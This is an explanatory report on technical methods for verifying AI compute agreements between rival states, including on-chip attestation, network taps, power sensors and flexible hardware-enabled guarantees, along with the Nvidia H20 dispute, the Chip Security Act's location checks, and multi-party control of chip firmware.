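The verifier could also give each chip a password at start-up, which the firmware would keep only in working memory, so losing power would erase it. An electricity meter could independently confirm that the chip had stayed on. But neither method would detect an attacker who took over the firmware without a restart, and a meter can't identify firmware.

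These methods are mainly useful against a dishonest operator. All of them except the meter rely on the chip's circuits and keys, so a dishonest designer could build a chip that kept the counter at zero and answered every query correctly.

### On-chip proof or external devices

The argument for on-chip proof is that only the chip has direct access to the code and data it uses. An outside device has to infer them, which leaves more room for error and evasion. Many chips also have secure boot and some form of attestation already.

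The same chip both runs the workload and reports on it. Improving the chip's security can delay the product or reduce its performance. According to the RAND paper, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some flaws are permanent, and the paper estimates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

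External devices can be much simpler, and states could add some of them to existing servers. Both sides would agree on one open design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The inspected state would also limit what the devices could transmit. This is still a lot of work, but a simple sensor is easier to vet than an accelerator with 80 billion transistors.

| Approach | Main assumptions | What existed by late 2026 |
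|---|---|---|
| On-chip reports | The chip's circuits and keys are honest | Commercial products, but none designed for a colluding vendor |
| Network taps | No data bypasses the taps, and analysts can match it to declared jobs | Detailed designs |
| Power sensors | The operator can't touch the sensor or corrupt its reference recording | Experiments on GPUs |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The enclosure resists tampering, and both sides trust the processor inside | Research and design studies |

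A network tap copies data as it travels between machines. A tap on a server might handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Nobody has worked out how to show from this data that a cluster ran only its declared jobs. Confidential computing can also interfere with this method, because encryption between the chips would hide the data from the tap.

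Cankaya and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by monitoring only the data centre's links to the outside world. Their proposed device hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

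This design doesn't require both states to trust the same processor. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so the operator can check that the verifier receives only correct hashes. The device also changes features of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its timing and some random-looking numbers in its header. The two states generate replacement numbers with a coin-flip protocol. Typically, the first state commits to a number by publishing its hash, the second announces its own number, and the first then reveals its number. They combine the two numbers, so neither state can choose the result.

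Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design in June 2026, but expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out of the data centre over the monitored links, but it would not prevent the training itself. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a drive.

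### Detecting training from electric current

Power sensors have had the most direct test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson then trained a program to recognize permitted work, which was answering questions with a model or idling, and to flag anything else.

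The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier in 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp had instead built a program that learned from labelled examples of training. That program's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88% for one disguise it had not seen, although an additional test brought the rate back to at least 98%.

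The weak point was the reference recording because, as with firmware, whoever supplies the reference can decide what passes. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the reference periods would exceed it. When 90 seconds of training (18 periods) contaminated a recording of about half an hour, the threshold rose so far that in one run the program missed all the hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training over 99% of the time, so testing it with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem.

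These are strong results for an inexpensive kind of evidence, but they come from one GPU running a small, 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector. A sensor also provides little evidence about firmware. It could show that a chip was training a model when its certificates indicated it was idle, which would prove that something was wrong with the certificates.

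### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combine features of both approaches. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, reads all the data and instructions that pass, and enforces agreed rules. Ideally, its design would be open and standardised.

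The verifier then vets a small processor instead of a whole accelerator. But the enclosure has to stay secure for years in a building the inspected state controls. The guarantee processor also has its own firmware and keys, so the four problems with an untrusted designer would apply to it too, on a smaller scale. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers retrofitted hardware and versions that change only the accelerator's firmware. A firmware-only version would be easier to deploy, but the verifier would again have to trust the accelerator.

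In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as conceptual. By then, funders had granted $4.1 million for research on them, according to the RAND paper.

External devices look like the better starting point between rivals, because they can work with existing chips and both sides can take them apart. On-chip reports could add precision later. RAND assessed in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around both methods until research had progressed substantially. Using several independent methods would help, since a cheating state would have to defeat all of them in a consistent way.

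### China, Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia sold the H20, a less advanced AI chip, to Chinese customers under US export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. In it, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator described no specific flaw.

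Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and later published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that its GPUs have no such features and should never have them. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

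Neither the accusation nor the denial contained evidence that an outsider could test. An attestation report from an H20 would not have settled the dispute, because trusting the report also requires trusting Nvidia. Publishing the firmware's source code would have helped address suspicions about the firmware, but not about the circuits.

### Location checks in US law

China's suspicion had a basis in American politics. Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. He planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. In August 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to chips to track their location better, according to Taipei Times (2025).

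The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, focuses on chip location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would allow on-site audits, certifications by US-based companies, checks based on "pings", or other methods approved by the Commerce Secretary. An August 2025 version would require chips to have a location mechanism before export, starting within a year of enactment.

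In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives four milliseconds after the server sends the challenge must come from within about 400 kilometres. A chip can delay its answer to seem further away, but it can't seem closer. But if a smuggler had copied the chip's key, a computer in the approved country could answer while the chip was in China. Proof of location therefore also depends on the chip's keys and firmware.

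Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that a ping-based system is affordable and would produce useful leads, but has significant shortcomings. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads, and servers run by a third party that the US government has certified. Such an operator might reassure a chip company's competitors, but a Chinese regulator would hardly consider it neutral.

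The industry has been less clear about feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this claim, summarising an MIT Technology Review article. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

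In December 2025, Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

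### Who may change the firmware

Anyone who controls the firmware that enforces an agreement could also use it for sabotage. During a crisis, a state could halt its rival's data centres by withholding licences. A criminal who stole the keys could do the same.

NVIDIA argues that any built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but its argument is strong against one that is secret or controlled by a single government. It is weaker against a published mechanism that several governments must operate together.

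The RAND paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. FlexHEGs could work in a similar way, with a group of states setting the rules. The number of signatures the chip requires would determine who could abuse the system:

| Signatures needed to change the firmware | What this prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Nothing | That state can install malicious firmware |
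| Both rivals | Sabotage through an update that only one wants | Either can block an urgent security fix |
| Any three of five states | A veto or an attack by one or two states | Three allied states can overrule the others |

If a chip needs both states' signatures only for firmware changes, it keeps running its current firmware when they disagree. If it also needs a new licence every month, requiring both states to sign each one would increase the risk of a shutdown, because either could stop the chip by refusing.

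RAND describes a milder version of licensing in which the inspected state issues its own licences from a few of its own chips. The verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so it learns about every licence but can't refuse one. The inspected state would keep spare licensing chips in secure storage in case of sabotage.

The chip itself still has to count the signatures, so the states would have to inspect the counting circuit before they could rely on any of these rules.
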